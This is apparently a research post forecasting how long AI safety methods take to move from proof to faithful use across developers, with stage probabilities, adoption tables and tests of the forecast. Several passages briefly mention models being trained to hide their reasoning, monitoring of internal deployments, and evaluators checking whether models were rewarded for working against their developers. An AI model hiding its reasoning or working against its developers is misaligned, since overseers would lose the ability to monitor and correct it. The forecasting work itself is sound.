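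If a method improves the product, developers can start using it regularly with the next model update. The neutral estimate of 6 months is close to the median of the five cases, and 18 months allows for a method that no one prioritizes. A company will probably adopt a burdensome method only after an accident or under outside pressure, which may take years. Adoption time also depends on when in training the method is applied. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) proposes adding synthetic documents to the data a model first learns from, which needs no new algorithm and seems to reduce capability only slightly. It argues that developers are more likely to use safety techniques with these properties. But they can apply this one only when they next train a model from scratch, while they can add a method used later in training to an existing model.

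A commercially neutral method should take about 18 months to spread to three developers. That is a little less than the two years from Mansfield's adjusted average, because AI researchers often move between companies. Competition should halve the 18 months for a method that improves the product, but if a method is costly, each company has a reason to wait for its rivals. The most likely adopters are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which published 114 of the 127 safety papers that the Future of Life Institute counted from 2023 to May 2026. Four of the nine companies in the institute's index published none, so spread to all nine would take much longer.

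Coverage means that the three companies use the method on all their main models, including those that only employees can use. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took about four months to extend monitoring to every internal deployment that uses tools, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, in which companies assessed their own progress, OpenAI was still putting its safety framework into practice about a year after rewriting it. Anthropic and Meta said that they had carried out most of their frameworks, and Google DeepMind said that it had carried out all of its own.

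The high estimates for faithful use, which audits would have to confirm, are long because Anthropic's errors with the chain of thought continued for most of a year. Companies may also weaken a method that reduces capability in order to recover what was lost.

### Why the totals mislead

Adding the five low estimates gives the right low total only if all the stages run fast together. If the stages were independent, the chance that all five would be shorter than their low estimates would be 1 in 100,000. Adding the high estimates has the same problem. For a neutral method with independent stages, a reasonable estimate of the total is about 40 to 120 months, with a midpoint near 70, assuming that the logarithm of each stage's length follows a bell curve. The midpoint is higher than 54 because one very slow stage adds more time than one very fast stage saves.

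The stages are not independent, however, because a serious accident would speed up several of them and a price war would slow several. The true range is therefore wider than 40 to 120 months but narrower than the full 18 to 150.

Some methods will never complete every stage. The next table gives rough guesses at the chance that a method completes each stage, given that it completed the previous one.

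| Stage | Improves the product | Neutral | Costs capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof on a large model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| First regular use | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| Spread to three developers | 90% | 60% | 25% |
| Coverage of their main models | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Faithful use | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| **All five** | **37%** | **12%** | **2%** |

The 54 months for a neutral method therefore apply only to the one method in eight that completes the adoption process. A forecast that gave the months without the percentages would be far too optimistic.

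A forecast made in 2017 for training on human preferences would have been wrong. The forecast is that a method that improves the product will reach three developers in at most 51 months, but this one took 73. The main reason is probably that nobody was selling chatbots in 2017, so the method had no product to improve. Counted from 2020, it took 34 months, which is within the forecast range. The constitution method and the written policies also fit the forecast, but this is weak support because the estimates are partly based on those cases.

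### Model generations as a clock

Months are a misleading unit for forecasting adoption if models change much faster than laws or companies do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated June 30, nine months and two versions after Sonnet 4.5, or one release every four and a half months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* (2026) reports the release of OpenAI's 6.2 models, which were out by late November 2026, five steps after GPT-5.4 in March. Those steps took about seven weeks each, though some were small updates.

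At Anthropic's pace, the central forecast is that a method that improves the product would reach three developers in 4 model generations, a neutral one in 7 and a costly one in 15. A neutral method would need 12 generations to complete all five stages.

The models would also be much more capable by then. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. If task length tripled in that year, it doubled about every 7.6 months. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time closer to four months. Over the 33 months that a neutral method needs to reach three developers, tasks would become 20 times longer at the slower rate and about 300 times longer at the faster one. Neither figure is a prediction, since Bengio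 and colleagues warn that progress could slow, continue or speed up before 2030. But even after a 20-fold increase, evidence from the original model would be a poor guide to the models in use.

Faster model releases shorten only some stages of adoption. A developer that releases a model every two months has more chances to add a method, but outside audits and legislation still take months. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases. Slower releases give researchers more time to test a method on each generation of models.

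### What would shorten each stage

AI systems that do research could shorten the proof stage more than any other. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and the figure covers all its AI research, so the share for alignment research could be quite different. Even if such systems cut the proof stage from nine months to one, the central estimate of the total time for a neutral method would fall only from 54 months to 46. Redwood also expects AI workers to miss errors like Anthropic's, which would lengthen the last stage.

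A method reaches first regular use sooner if its inventors supply working code. Its spread depends more on how rivals behave, and a binding rule would affect spread the most. If a rule raised the chances of spread and coverage to 90 percent each, a costly method's chance of completing all five stages would rise from 2 to 13 percent. That chance would still be low because regulators seldom require a method that no company has used.

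Automated checks could shorten the time developers take to use a method as intended. For example, Redwood suggests changing a model's chain of thought, leaving the rest of its answer alone, and seeing whether the grade changes. If it does, the grader has access to the chain of thought.

Outside evaluators could help too. On September 12, 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to embed independent evaluators with the same access as employees. About nine weeks later, on November 16, the company signed agreements with four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months to check, among other things, whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they provide less access than Altman pledged.

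### Objections to forecasting at all

There are too few adopters for ordinary statistics. If a new method is comparable to the five AI cases, it has a 1 in 6 chance of taking longer than all of them, and we can't tell from the data how much longer. Nearly all the first uses come from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a change of leadership at either company could also make past adoption times poor predictors of future ones.

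Secrecy is a more serious problem, because the dates record when a company disclosed a practice, not when the practice began. The Future of Life Institute asked companies which principles they supported for keeping a model's reasoning readable. OpenAI and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, agreed that companies should be cautious about training that could teach models to hide their reasoning, but neither selected the principle that companies should disclose such training. Forecasters can reduce the problem by predicting documented use, which outsiders can check, but safety depends on actual use.

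The rules are also changing quickly, sometimes without legislation. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 model within days of its release. Mowshowitz's *AI #176 Part 2* reports that GPT-5.6 became available in July after the government delayed it, and quotes a departing White House adviser as saying that President Trump would never set up a formal licensing system. A government that can hold back a model without a licensing law could also require a safety method without one, but past cases give no good estimate of how likely that is.

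A forecast can change what it predicts. If lawmakers hear that a method will take seven years to spread, they may require it and make the forecast wrong. Companies that hear the same forecast may feel less pressure to adopt the method before their rivals. In 1981 the FAA expected airlines to adopt collision warnings voluntarily, which gave it less reason to require them. Forecasters would reduce this problem by publishing one forecast that assumes the method is required and another that assumes it isn't, so readers could see how much their own decisions matter.

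### What would prove the forecast wrong

The chain-of-thought rule can be used to test the forecast against specific dates. It counts as neutral because it places little burden on developers. The central estimate is that three developers will document it by December 2027, 33 months after publication. Missing that date would not refute the forecast, because the range extends to September 2032. Other observations would be stronger evidence against it.

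| Observation | What it would refute |
|---|---|
| Three developers document a costly method within 21 months, with no rule requiring it | The assumption that lost capability causes most of the delay |
| A method that improves the product still has fewer than three users after 51 months | The assumption that competition spreads useful methods quickly |
| Audits at three companies find a new method applied correctly within three months of full coverage | The long estimates for faithful use |
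| Company records show years of undisclosed use before the documented dates | The calibration set, which would then measure disclosure instead of adoption |

A single stage falling outside its range could be chance, so forecasters should also count how often this happens. If the ranges are right and the stages are independent, about one stage in five should fall outside its range. Three or more misses among the first five stages that anyone can date would then happen only about 6 percent of the time, so that many misses would be a good reason to widen the ranges.
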